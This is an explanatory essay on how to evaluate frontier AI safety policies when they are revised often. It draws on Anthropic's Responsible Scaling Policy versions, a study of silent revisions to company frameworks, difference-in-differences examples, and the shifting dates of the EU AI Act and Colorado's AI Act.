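# Learning Which AI Safety Policies Worked When the Policies Keep Changing

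## What it takes to show that a safety policy worked

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies on how they test those models for severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and on what they will do if they find something dangerous. Some governments now have laws on the same subject. Policy evaluation can help find out whether any of these rules made AI safer, but it is unusually difficult here because the rules keep changing.

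Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. It released a full rewrite, version 3.0, on 24 February 2026 and revised it on 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July. The July text, version 3.4, was still the newest when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. A version here means the exact text of a policy in force between two dates, whether or not it has a number. Version 3.1, which began on 2 April, lasted 27 days.

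An evaluator could say a fair amount about the wording of version 3.1. In its log of updates, Anthropic (2026) called the changes minor and described two of them. One defined more clearly the point at which AI has taken over AI research, and the other stated that the company remains free to pause development even where the policy does not require it. In *Silent Revision*, a study of how AI companies rewrite their safety policies, Zhu (2026) traced 61 commitments from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found five material changes. A material change alters what a commitment covers, when it applies, who must act, how binding it is, what the company discloses or what follows from a result.

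The evaluator could say almost nothing about the effect on risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) required the company to publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months and to commission an outside check on its compliance about once a year. Both intervals are longer than the 27 days that Version 3.1 was in force. The second Risk Report appeared on 14 August and covered February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and at least five versions of the policy applied during that period. Outside reviewers had the same trouble. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its review of one section of the first Risk Report on 8 May, nine days after Version 3.1 ceased to be in force. The review came in two editions, one for the report as METR had received it and one for the report as METR expected Anthropic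 to amend it.

### Frameworks, test suites and laws

The RSP is an example of a safety framework, a company's published policy on how it tests for and limits severe risks from its most capable models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had one by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Each company writes its own. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards.

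To find out whether a model has reached such a level, a developer runs an evaluation suite, which is a collection of tests. To assess the biological risks of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested how well it could automate work on acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark. Developers choose the tests and write many of them, while outside groups supply others.

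California's AI safety law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. If they materially modify the framework, they must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. Developers decide most of the framework's content. Anthropic meets the law through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which according to Zhu went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. One company can therefore have two sets of rules that change at different times.

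### Four requirements

Showing that a policy worked requires a defined policy, evidence that the company applied it, an outcome measured the same way throughout, and a counterfactual. The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same company or country over the same period without the policy. All four are harder to provide when the policy keeps changing.

An evaluator can't test the claim that "the RSP reduced the risk of a biological attack" without specifying which version of the RSP it refers to. In version 3.1, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons applied to AI that could "significantly help" threat actors. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, which is narrower. But version 3.4 also sets a lower bar for severity, requiring damage comparable with that of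 COVID-19 or worse, where version 3.1 required damage far beyond it. An evaluator who treats these as one threshold is averaging over two different rules. Much of the text stays the same, though. The promise to "maintain or improve on" a set of safeguards called ASL-3, which includes automatic filters against requests for help with weapons, reads the same in both versions. An evaluator studying that promise has months of data, and for many purposes the commitment will be a better unit of study than the version.

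That same promise shows why evaluators need evidence that a policy was applied. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. Roughly 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but an evaluator who relied on the written policy would have credited the filters with protection they were not giving on those platforms. The problem is worse when a version of a policy is in force only briefly, because the evaluator then needs to know the exact days a safeguard was off. The Next Web dates the repair only to "April 2026", so the filters could have been off for all of version 3.1's 27 days or for none of them.

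Outcomes are also hard to measure, because these policies are meant to prevent catastrophes and evaluators can't wait for those to happen. They rely instead on test scores, incidents and the developer's own rating of the risk, each of which can change while the underlying risk stays the same. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from its models as very low. In August, after finding the gap in its filters, it revised the February rating to low. The risk an evaluator records for February therefore depends on which report they use. Anthropic's clearest tests of whether AI can automate its research have also saturated, meaning that models score so high that further gains no longer register, so a flat score on these tests is not evidence that a policy held back progress.

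Incidents can come to light long after the policy version they happened under has been replaced. A follow-up letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar concerns safety failures during the company's model evaluations. The earliest happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts on 23 July, when version 3.4 was already in force. An incident count for version 3.1 drawn up in May would have missed that failure.

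The counterfactual is the hardest of the four to supply, since no one can observe Anthropic in April 2026 without version 3.1. An evaluator has to estimate it, most obviously from the same company a little earlier. But Anthropic also posted new rules on 24 March for staff who report breaches of the RSP, and on 2 April it revised its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public safety goals. SB 53 had been in effect for three months. Any difference between March and April could be due to any of these, or to a new model.

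### Confounding, and a comparison in four numbers

Confounding means mistaking the effect of something else that changed for the effect of the policy. Zhu's data contain a real example involving SB 53, which requires companies to justify changes and so might make them more open about what they alter. Zhu split the revisions by whether the newer text came before or after the law took effect on 1 January 2026, and measured the share of material changes that a reader could not properly identify from the company's own account. The share was 60% before that date and 67% after it.

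Zhu does not conclude that the law backfired, noting that so few revisions "support no causal claim". The groups also differ in which companies they include. OpenAI appears only in the earlier group, and Meta, Microsoft and Naver only in the later one. Just two companies appear in both, and they moved in opposite directions: Anthropic from 56% to 67%, and Google DeepMind from 75% to 48%. Anthropic also switched from an itemised list of changes to a narrative announcement, while Google DeepMind did the reverse. Zhu could not distinguish the effect of style from chance across the whole sample, so style may not be the explanation either. A plain before-and-after comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the law from the effects of the mix of companies and the way each one chose to write.

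A common remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an outcome where a policy was adopted with the change where it was not. In an invented example, company A adopts a new safeguard rule and company B does not. The outcome is how many of every 1,000 attacks in a fixed test get past each company's safeguards.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A (adopts the rule) | 40 | 22 | −18 |
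| Company B (does not) | 36 | 27 | −9 |

Looking at A alone, one would credit the rule with preventing 18 successful attacks per 1,000. But B improved by 9 without the rule, perhaps because safeguards were getting better everywhere. The estimate subtracts B's change from A's:

(22 − 40) − (27 − 36) = −18 + 9 = −9

On this reckoning A would have reached 31 without the rule. It reached 22, so the rule accounts for 9.

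The counterfactual of 31 assumes that A would otherwise have improved by the same absolute amount as B, which no one can check directly. B's attacks fell by a quarter. If A's would also have fallen by a quarter, the counterfactual is 30 and the effect is 8. The difference is small here, but when companies have very different starting points, the choice between absolute and proportional change can reverse the sign of the estimated effect. And with only one company on each side, anything peculiar to A or B during the period affects the estimate.

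If A switches halfway through to a harder test, on which the same system lets through 50% more attacks, A's second figure becomes 33 instead of 22. The calculation then gives (33 − 40) − (27 − 36) = +2, so the rule appears to have caused two successful attacks per 1,000 when it actually prevented nine.

Comparing a company with a competitor can also mislead if the competitor copied the policy. In the post announcing version 3.0 of its RSP, Anthropic (2026) listed among the policy's successes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. If Anthropic is right about its influence, its competitors' figures include part of the RSP's effect, and subtracting them would make the policy look less effective than it was.

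### Why the rules change

Companies have decent reasons to change their safety policies. When Anthropic wrote the first RSP in 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. By version 3.0, they could browse the web, run code and operate computers, and a policy written for chat programs would have left much of the newer risk uncovered.

Some early rules were also badly drafted. The first RSP called for testing every three months, but Anthropic found that this pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly, so in October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic has revised the threshold for automated AI research more than once. In version 3.0, "doubling" could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 specified the pace of progress. Anthropic rewrote the definition again in version 3.4 and acknowledged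 in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Other revisions were improvements by most standards. Version 3.2, for example, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

Leaving aside newly added commitments, Zhu found that 230 of 306 material changes across the industry weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Some of these changes may have been improvements. A longer testing interval, for example, is a weaker commitment but may produce better tests. Zvi (2026), in the critical commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules but argues for a much higher bar than they now apply, especially when a pending event prompts the change. The reason for a revision matters to an evaluator mainly because a rule that changes in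 response to the risk it governs is especially hard to assess.

Much of the disagreement about revision comes from confusing learning from a policy while it is in force with judging it afterwards. Anthropic was learning in this sense when it reviewed its first year under the RSP in October 2024 and reported several shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Fixing badly run tests requires candid, prompt feedback, but it doesn't require a counterfactual, meaning knowledge of what would have happened if the policy had not existed.

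We can judge whether the policy lowered risk only if all four requirements are met, and fixing the policy as we learn can make that harder. After the interval went from three months to six, a round of tests three days past the old deadline was no longer late. A simple count of missed deadlines before and after October 2024 would therefore show an improvement even if the teams worked exactly as before.

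Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial as part of establishing whether its models give real help with dangerous biology. It described the results as ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A trial like that can still give a sound answer about the older model, but the people deciding on safeguards for the newer one have to guess how well that answer applies to it.

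## Finding out which company rules applied on which date

To credit a safety policy with an outcome in April 2026, an evaluator first has to find the text that was in force that month. This is rarely easy, because companies post the newest version, keep only some of the older ones online and describe the changes in whatever form they choose. Zhu's September 2026 attempt to reconstruct the record is the most systematic, and covers the twelve developers that published frameworks after an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Evaluators can copy most of its method, but some of its headline numbers depend on fine judgements.

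### Collecting the files

Zhu looked for versions first on each company's framework page, then in announcement posts, and then in the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages. Logs kept by outsiders can help fill gaps. For example, the AI Policy Watchtower, run by a nonprofit called The Midas Project, records edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. Zhu used such logs only as leads, and never inferred a missing version from a gap in the version numbers.

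The evaluator should store every file exactly as the company published it, with a plain-text copy and a hash. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character produces a different string. Two people can compare hashes to confirm that they are reading the same document. The evaluator can also compare them to detect when a company has replaced a file without relabelling it, which Zhu found had happened nine times.

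Most of those swaps were trivial. Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, and Microsoft repaired some broken lettering. But Meta changed its rules. Its framework is dated 3 February 2025, but by 28 March the file, still labelled version 1.1, no longer covered models that only match the most advanced ones. Meta had also changed the trigger for refusing to release a model from a "catastrophic outcome" to a "threat scenario". A citation of "version 1.1" could refer to either text. Meta's edit and Microsoft's both produce a new hash, so someone still has to compare the texts to find out whether the rules changed.

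Anthropic had withdrawn the first three versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework by the time Zhu collected the files. Anthropic wrote in the changelog entry for the fourth version, dated 24 July 2026, that it had revised the threshold for automated AI research to align with version 3.4 of the RSP, which had taken effect 16 days earlier. The two documents may have set different thresholds during those 16 days, but outsiders can't check because the earlier framework text is no longer available.

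Zhu's corpus holds 43 framework versions and re-uploads, plus nine companion documents. The companions matter because a commitment that disappears from a framework may have moved into one of them, and because they change on their own schedule. For example, version 3.4 of the RSP includes a plan for Anthropic to become better at finding weaknesses in its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. The RSP only summarizes such plans, and the commitments themselves are made elsewhere, including in the Frontier Safety Roadmap. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed that goal on 6 October 2026 and removed it from the Roadmap on 19 October. The RSP stayed at version 3.4, so an evaluator who read only the RSP in November would have thought the goal was still pending.

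### Dates and lifetimes

An evaluator needs to know when each version of a policy was published and when it took effect. Anthropic prints the effective date on the cover of the RSP and, in version 3.4, promises to publish each new version on or before that date. But in February 2026 it internally released a revised policy for staff who report breaches, and it did not post that policy publicly until 24 March. An evaluator studying how staff behaved needs the February date, while one studying what outsiders could have known needs the March date. If a company gives no date, archived copies can narrow it down, because the change came after the last copy of the old text and no later than the first copy of the new one.

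The table shows how long each version of three companies' frameworks lasted. Anthropic's dates are the effective dates on its policy page, and the other two companies' dates come from Zhu's list.

| Framework | Version | Date | Days until the next version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 | 19 Sep 2023 | 392 |
| | 2.0 | 15 Oct 2024 | 167 |
| | 2.1 | 31 Mar 2025 | 44 |
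| | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 286 |
| | 3.0 | 24 Feb 2026 | 37 |
| | 3.1 | 2 Apr 2026 | 27 |
| | 3.2 | 29 Apr 2026 | 27 |
| | 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 43 |
| | 3.4 | 8 Jul 2026 | still current on 2 Dec 2026 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta | 18 Dec 2023 | 484 |
| | 2 | 15 Apr 2025 | newest in the September 2026 corpus |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | 263 |
| | 2.0 | 4 Feb 2025 | 230 |
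| | 3.0 | 22 Sep 2025 | 207 |
| | 3.1 | 17 Apr 2026 | newest in the September 2026 corpus |

Versions 3.0 to 3.3 of Anthropic's policy lasted a combined 134 days, less than half as long as version 2.2. OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept each version in place for most of a year or longer, which gives an evaluator more data on each version.

Even a long-lived version can be hard to identify once the company starts replacing it. OpenAI's version 2 was sixteen months old when *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. On the same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra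 did meet it. OpenAI attributed the threshold to "our Preparedness Framework" without giving a version number, so anyone who later wants to judge that decision will need a copy of the framework saved at the time.

### Tracing commitments from one version to the next

The next step is to split each text into commitments. Zhu counts any statement in which the company binds itself to a practice, with wording as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". Definitions, descriptions of risk and duties placed on other people don't count. A present-tense statement such as "we test every model" counts and ranks as high as "we will test every model", because policies usually state standing promises in the present tense.

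For each commitment in the older text, the coder then looks for the passage in the newer text that covers the same subject. A passage still counts as a match if it has been renumbered or reworded. The company may have kept the commitment, strengthened it, weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document. Finally, the coder looks in the newer text for commitments that have no counterpart in the older one and records them as additions.

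Evaluators should set rules for what counts as a weakened commitment before they start coding. Zhu ranks verbs in four levels, from "must" and "will" as the strongest, through "aim to" and "intend to", then "may" and "consider", to "recommend" as the weakest. Google DeepMind wrote in version 2.0 that a model's safety case "will be updated" and in version 3.0 that it "may be updated if deemed necessary", so the commitment fell two levels. Dropping an item from a list that follows "including" is a material change because the list defines what the commitment covers, whereas a list that follows "for example" only illustrates it. Zhu counts a commitment as weakened if it becomes stronger in one respect and weaker in another, which clearly raises the count of weakened commitments.

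The last thing to code is disclosure, meaning whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. The account can be a changelog, a version history, an announcement or a redline (a copy marked to show every word added or removed). Posts by employees in a personal capacity don't count as company disclosure, though an evaluator can use them to understand the change. For example, on the day version 3.0 of the RSP came out, an insider's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *responsible scaling policy v3*, went into more detail than the official announcement, but its author presented the views as "my own, not Anthropic's".

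Meta fully disclosed a weakening in its second framework. The old text ruled out releasing a high-risk model, while the new text allows it with sufficient safeguards, and Meta listed this change explicitly in its log. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to every twelve, which it described as "adjusting the update cadence". A reader would learn that the timing had changed but not that it had slowed, so Zhu codes the change as partially announced. OpenAI added a footnote under which models derived from a model below its High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This is a silent change because none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentions it.

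Zhu combines these codes into a silent revision rate with two forms. If M is the number of material changes, S the number of silent ones and P the number partially announced, then

strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

The strict rate counts a vague mention as silence and the lenient rate does not.

### How much companies disclosed

Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive policy versions. Companies had published some account of eight of those revisions, which contained 392 material changes. They did not announce 118 of these changes (30%) and only partially announced another 134, so 252 (64%) were not fully announced.

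| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
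| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. The rate measures how complete an account is, so it cannot be calculated for xAI, and the pooled figures leave out the company that disclosed least. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

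Changelogs don't contain enough detail for an evaluator to date a commitment, and longer ones are not much better. Across the eight revisions, the strict rate had little relation to the number of words in the company's account. It fell somewhat as the number of separate items rose, with a rank correlation of −0.58, but eight revisions are too few to establish this relationship.

Companies weakened, removed or relocated 230 commitments, which make up 75% of the material changes other than additions. The share is still 70% without the 54 mixed cases that the coding rule counted as weakenings. The pattern isn't universal. Google DeepMind strengthened ten commitments and weakened six when it moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, and Meta's second framework added 57 commitments.

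On the strict reading, companies were silent about 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. The share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions, though some revisions contain only two or four strengthenings. Zhu reports a p-value of 0.022 for the pooled difference, from a test that treats every change as independent. Zhu warns about another comparison that this kind of test overstates precision because changes cluster within revisions, and the same caution applies here.

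On the lenient reading, the gap shrinks to 33% against 30%, so companies left out weakenings altogether about as often as strengthenings. But they mentioned 37% of weakenings without making the direction clear, compared with 22% of strengthenings. Anyone who cites the gap as evidence that companies hide bad news should say that it comes almost entirely from vague wording.

### The rewrite of Anthropic's policy

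The largest revision in the corpus replaced Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Zhu traced 69 commitments from the older text and found that nine had no material change. Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56, strengthened four and added 26 new ones, for 86 material changes in total. Of these, 27 were silent and 31 were partially announced. The strict rate counts both groups and is 58/86, or 67%. The lenient rate counts only the silent changes and is 27/86, or 31%.

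| Commitment in version 2.2 | Counterpart in version 3.0 | Zhu's coding |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training a model whose abilities require stronger security until that security is in place | Delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only while Anthropic has a significant lead | Weakened, announced |
| Delete model weights in some security situations | None | Removed, announced |
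| Run a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of other improvements | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Weakened, partially announced |
| Keep a list of further capabilities that may need stronger safeguards | None | Removed, silent |
| Develop plans for independent audits and tests of security | General statements about security testing in the Frontier Compliance Framework | Relocated, silent |

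The judgements can be close, as in the second row. Anthropic's announcement never mentioned deleting weights, but it described a move to "more realistic unilateral commitments" and explained the reasons at length. Zhu first coded the change as partially announced and later decided that the general statement covered it. Another careful coder might have kept the first answer. The audit commitment also changed category on review, from removed to relocated, after a search of the companion document found a much vaguer counterpart.

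Zhu counted more than 14,000 words in Anthropic's account of this revision, but the changelog inside the policy covers the revision in two sentences, one of which is a link. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the RSP since the previous report, so the evaluator should look there as well.

Tracing a rule through successive versions can also correct a broad summary. Zhu found that Anthropic's general promise to pause changed in version 2.0 of its RSP. Anthropic had previously committed to pause or delay whenever it could not meet its own safety procedures, but it now promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a promise in the first RSP to pause if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, and treats the policy's main elements as continuing through version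 2.2. That is fair as an overview, since version 2.2 still contained a promise to pause training. In the 2.0 changelog, Anthropic also described itself as maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It could argue that interim measures were adequate safeguards, because the policy required them to give the same level of assurance. But a study that treats "the pause commitment" as one rule from 2023 to February 2026 merges two different promises.

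### What a redline adds

Anthropic has published redlines for five of the eight revisions of its RSP, but not for the 3.0 rewrite. A redline shows every edit, so Zhu scores redlined revisions as zero by definition. Zhu tested this on the revision from 3.0 to 3.1, which made five material changes.

Four of the five changes weaken the policy and one adds to it. The redline has 15 marked passages, of which six are editorial and the other nine produce all five changes. A reader relying only on Anthropic's prose accounts would have missed one change entirely, to which internal models a Risk Report covers. Another, to how the company uses staff feedback on those reports, is in the changelog, but with no indication of whether it strengthens or weakens the policy. The omission rate is 40% if both are counted (the strict rate) and 20% if only the first is (the lenient rate).

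The two prose accounts also differ. Anthropic called the changes minor on its website, but in the document's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold for automated AI research. An evaluator who relied on the website might reasonably have treated versions 3.0 and 3.1 as one.

Redlines do not separate material edits from cosmetic ones, and Zhu notes that for two of the five changes, no text from Anthropic stated the direction. Redlines also do not show when an edit elsewhere changes what a sentence means. For example, Anthropic's promise to delay development while it is in the lead applies to "highly capable" models. In version 3.4, the threshold for automated AI research is "intended to reflect" the definition of that term, and Anthropic has revised the threshold twice since February. The promise may therefore cover different models now even if its wording has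 not changed. Evaluators should trace definitions along with the commitments that depend on them.

### How far to trust the coding

No human coded the changes independently of the author, Zhu, who designed the codebook, made the final decisions and held the hypothesis. The first pass and all the checks relied on Claude models, which are made by Anthropic, the company with the most versions in the corpus. Agreement among the models shows that the procedure is repeatable, but not that human readers would agree.

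As a check, two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty changes and commitments using the same codebook. Zhu measured each model's agreement with the final codes using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The models scored 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, but only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether it was announced, partially announced or silent. Those last two scores are below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreement about announcement was over whether a change was fully or only partially announced.

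The lenient rate also fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, mostly because changes first coded as silent were recoded as partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, so I would put more weight on it, although it depends on the boundary where the second coders disagreed most. On the sample, their strict rates were 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under the final codes.

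Splitting commitments into smaller units raises the measured rate of silent changes. If a company drops a three-part audit programme without mentioning it, the coder can record one silent change or three. When Zhu grouped changes by section of the document and counted a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Evaluators comparing companies should therefore use the same unit for all of them. No comparable figure exists for other industries, so nobody can yet tell whether 64% is unusually high.

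If a changelog omits a change, that is not evidence that the company meant to hide it. Changelog writers tend to summarise a revision by theme and can overlook changes to individual commitments. Zhu thinks this explains many of the omissions but not why weakened commitments are left out more often, which fits better with organisations presenting themselves favourably. Even that need not be deliberate, since the writers may be most enthusiastic about the new measures they worked on.

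### When the text changes and the practice may not

A separate group, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), reached similar conclusions about xAI and Google DeepMind using a different method. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Both companies revised their frameworks during the work, so the team could compare their scores before and after.

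In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. It had also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it may do so. Stelling and colleagues lowered xAI's scores for outside verification, escalation and information sharing.

Google DeepMind's version 3.0 replaced three named oversight councils with an "appropriate governance function" and cut a list of what its post-release monitoring should draw on. It also loosened a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Version 2.0 referred to progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020 to 2024 rates, whereas version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". Zhu points out that Google DeepMind's announcement described its capability definitions as "sharpened". Losing the number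 matters more to an evaluator than that adjective, because two people could now apply the threshold to the same evidence and reach different answers.

Scores like these apply only to the version of a policy that was scored. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the highest overall score, 34%, but the commitments they quote include the security audits that Anthropic dropped from the RSP in version 3.0. The 34% doesn't apply to Anthropic's policy after 24 February 2026 unless that policy is scored again.

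Stelling and colleagues also caution that a company might strengthen its internal processes while simplifying its public documents, or do the reverse. Some of the original commitments may also have been poorly calibrated. A dated record of the texts can show that xAI had removed its promise of outside testing from its published framework by August 2025, but not whether xAI ever began such tests or continued them afterward.

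## Dating laws that are postponed, replaced or withdrawn

Old laws are easier to find than old company policies, because legislatures publish each text with a number and a date. But a single law has several dates. Officials propose it, a legislature enacts it, its duties start to apply, and an authority gains the power to punish breaches. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, until 2 August 2026. An evaluator studying what changed "after the AI Act" has to choose among these dates, and the findings can depend on which one they choose.

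### How the date changes the estimate

Companies often change their conduct before a law applies, which economists call anticipation. In an invented example, a state requires companies to test their hiring software for bias and gives them a year's notice. The table shows the share of companies that run such tests.

| | Year before enactment | Year of notice | Year after the duty applies |
|---|---|---|---|
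| State with the law | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Similar states without it | 20% | 25% | 30% |

An evaluator who dates the law from when the duty applies will compare the last two columns, and difference-in-differences gives (50 − 35) − (30 − 25) = 10 percentage points. Dating the law from enactment gives (50 − 20) − (30 − 20) = 20 points. The second estimate is better because half of the law's effect arrived during the year of notice, and the first calculation counted that half as part of the baseline.

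Companies that expect a delay or a rewrite may instead put off even the tests they would have run without any law. If the share falls to 15% during the year of notice, the calculation from the application date becomes (50 − 15) − (30 − 25) = 30 points, which is 10 too many. The simplest protection against both errors is to leave the notice period out of the baseline and report it separately.

Whether a company prepares early or waits depends on how likely it thinks a legal duty is to take effect on time. Suppose early preparation costs $100,000 and a last-minute rush costs $130,000. If p is the probability that the duty takes effect on time, and a company that waits pays nothing if the duty is delayed or dropped, waiting costs $130,000 × p on average. Early preparation is cheaper only when p is above about 77%, so modest doubt about the date can lead a company to put off the work. A dated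 record of a law should therefore include the proposals, lawsuits and provisional deals that changed what companies expected.

### The EU AI Act

Article 113 of the original *EU AI Act* set a general start date of 2 August 2026, with earlier dates for some duties and a later one for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed this timetable when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main group of duties would have applied.

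| Duty | Original start | Current start | State on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 Feb 2025 | Unchanged | Applies |
| AI literacy of staff | 2 Feb 2025 | Unchanged | Applies in a weaker form |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 Aug 2025 | Unchanged | Applies, with fines possible since 2 Aug 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 Aug 2026 | 2 Dec 2026 for systems already on the market | Applies |
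| Bans on AI for non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 Dec 2026 | Has applied for three days |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 Aug 2026 | 2 Dec 2027 | Does not apply yet |
| High-risk products, such as medical devices | 2 Aug 2027 | 2 Aug 2028 | Does not apply yet |

The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* describes the provisional deal that negotiators reached the following May. The legal deadline for high-risk uses remained 2 August 2026 for the 250 days between the proposal and the amendment's entry into force, but a well-informed company had good reason to doubt it would hold. A survey of compliance work from that period would partly measure how likely companies thought a deal was.

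Lawmakers postponed the dates for the high-risk rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Since the delay was partly a response to this lack of preparation, an evaluator shouldn't treat it as a chance event that created two comparable periods.

The duties on general-purpose models are the best candidates for evaluation. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the amendment did not suspend them. Developers have had to comply for sixteen months, but the Commission could not fine them for the first twelve. An evaluator could compare the documents that developers published during those twelve months with those published since, but would need to sort models by release date, because models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

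The literacy duty is another candidate. For 540 days, companies had to take measures to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Lawmakers then softened the duty, so companies now have to take measures to "support the development of" that understanding but do not have to guarantee a particular level. Comparing staff training records from before and after 27 July 2026 could show whether the wording mattered.

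No one can yet measure whether the high-risk rules reduce discrimination or accidents, because no company has had to follow them. Researchers can already study how companies prepare for the rules, using early spending and draft documentation. Later studies will have to account for an exemption for older systems. If a company places one unit of a system on the market before the start date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Companies therefore have a reason to release products early and avoid significant design changes. Researchers who simply compare products released just before and just after December 2027 could mistake the results of this incentive for an effect of the rules on safety.

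### Colorado's AI Act

In 2024, Colorado passed what its supporters called the first comprehensive AI law in the United States. It would have required companies that use AI for decisions about jobs, loans or housing to manage the risk of discrimination and assess their systems every year. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked lawmakers to revisit it before it took effect. They failed to agree on changes in 2025 and postponed its effective date instead, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

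| Date | Event | Start date after the event |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Polis signs the original act, SB 24-205 | 1 Feb 2026 |
| 28 Aug 2025 | Polis signs a postponement, SB 25B-004 | 30 Jun 2026 |
| 27 Apr 2026 | A federal court bars enforcement | 30 Jun 2026, without enforcement |
| 14 May 2026 | Polis signs a narrower replacement, SB 26-189 | 1 Jan 2027 |

Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) reports the postponement. The court acted after Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law and Colorado's attorney general agreed to a pause.

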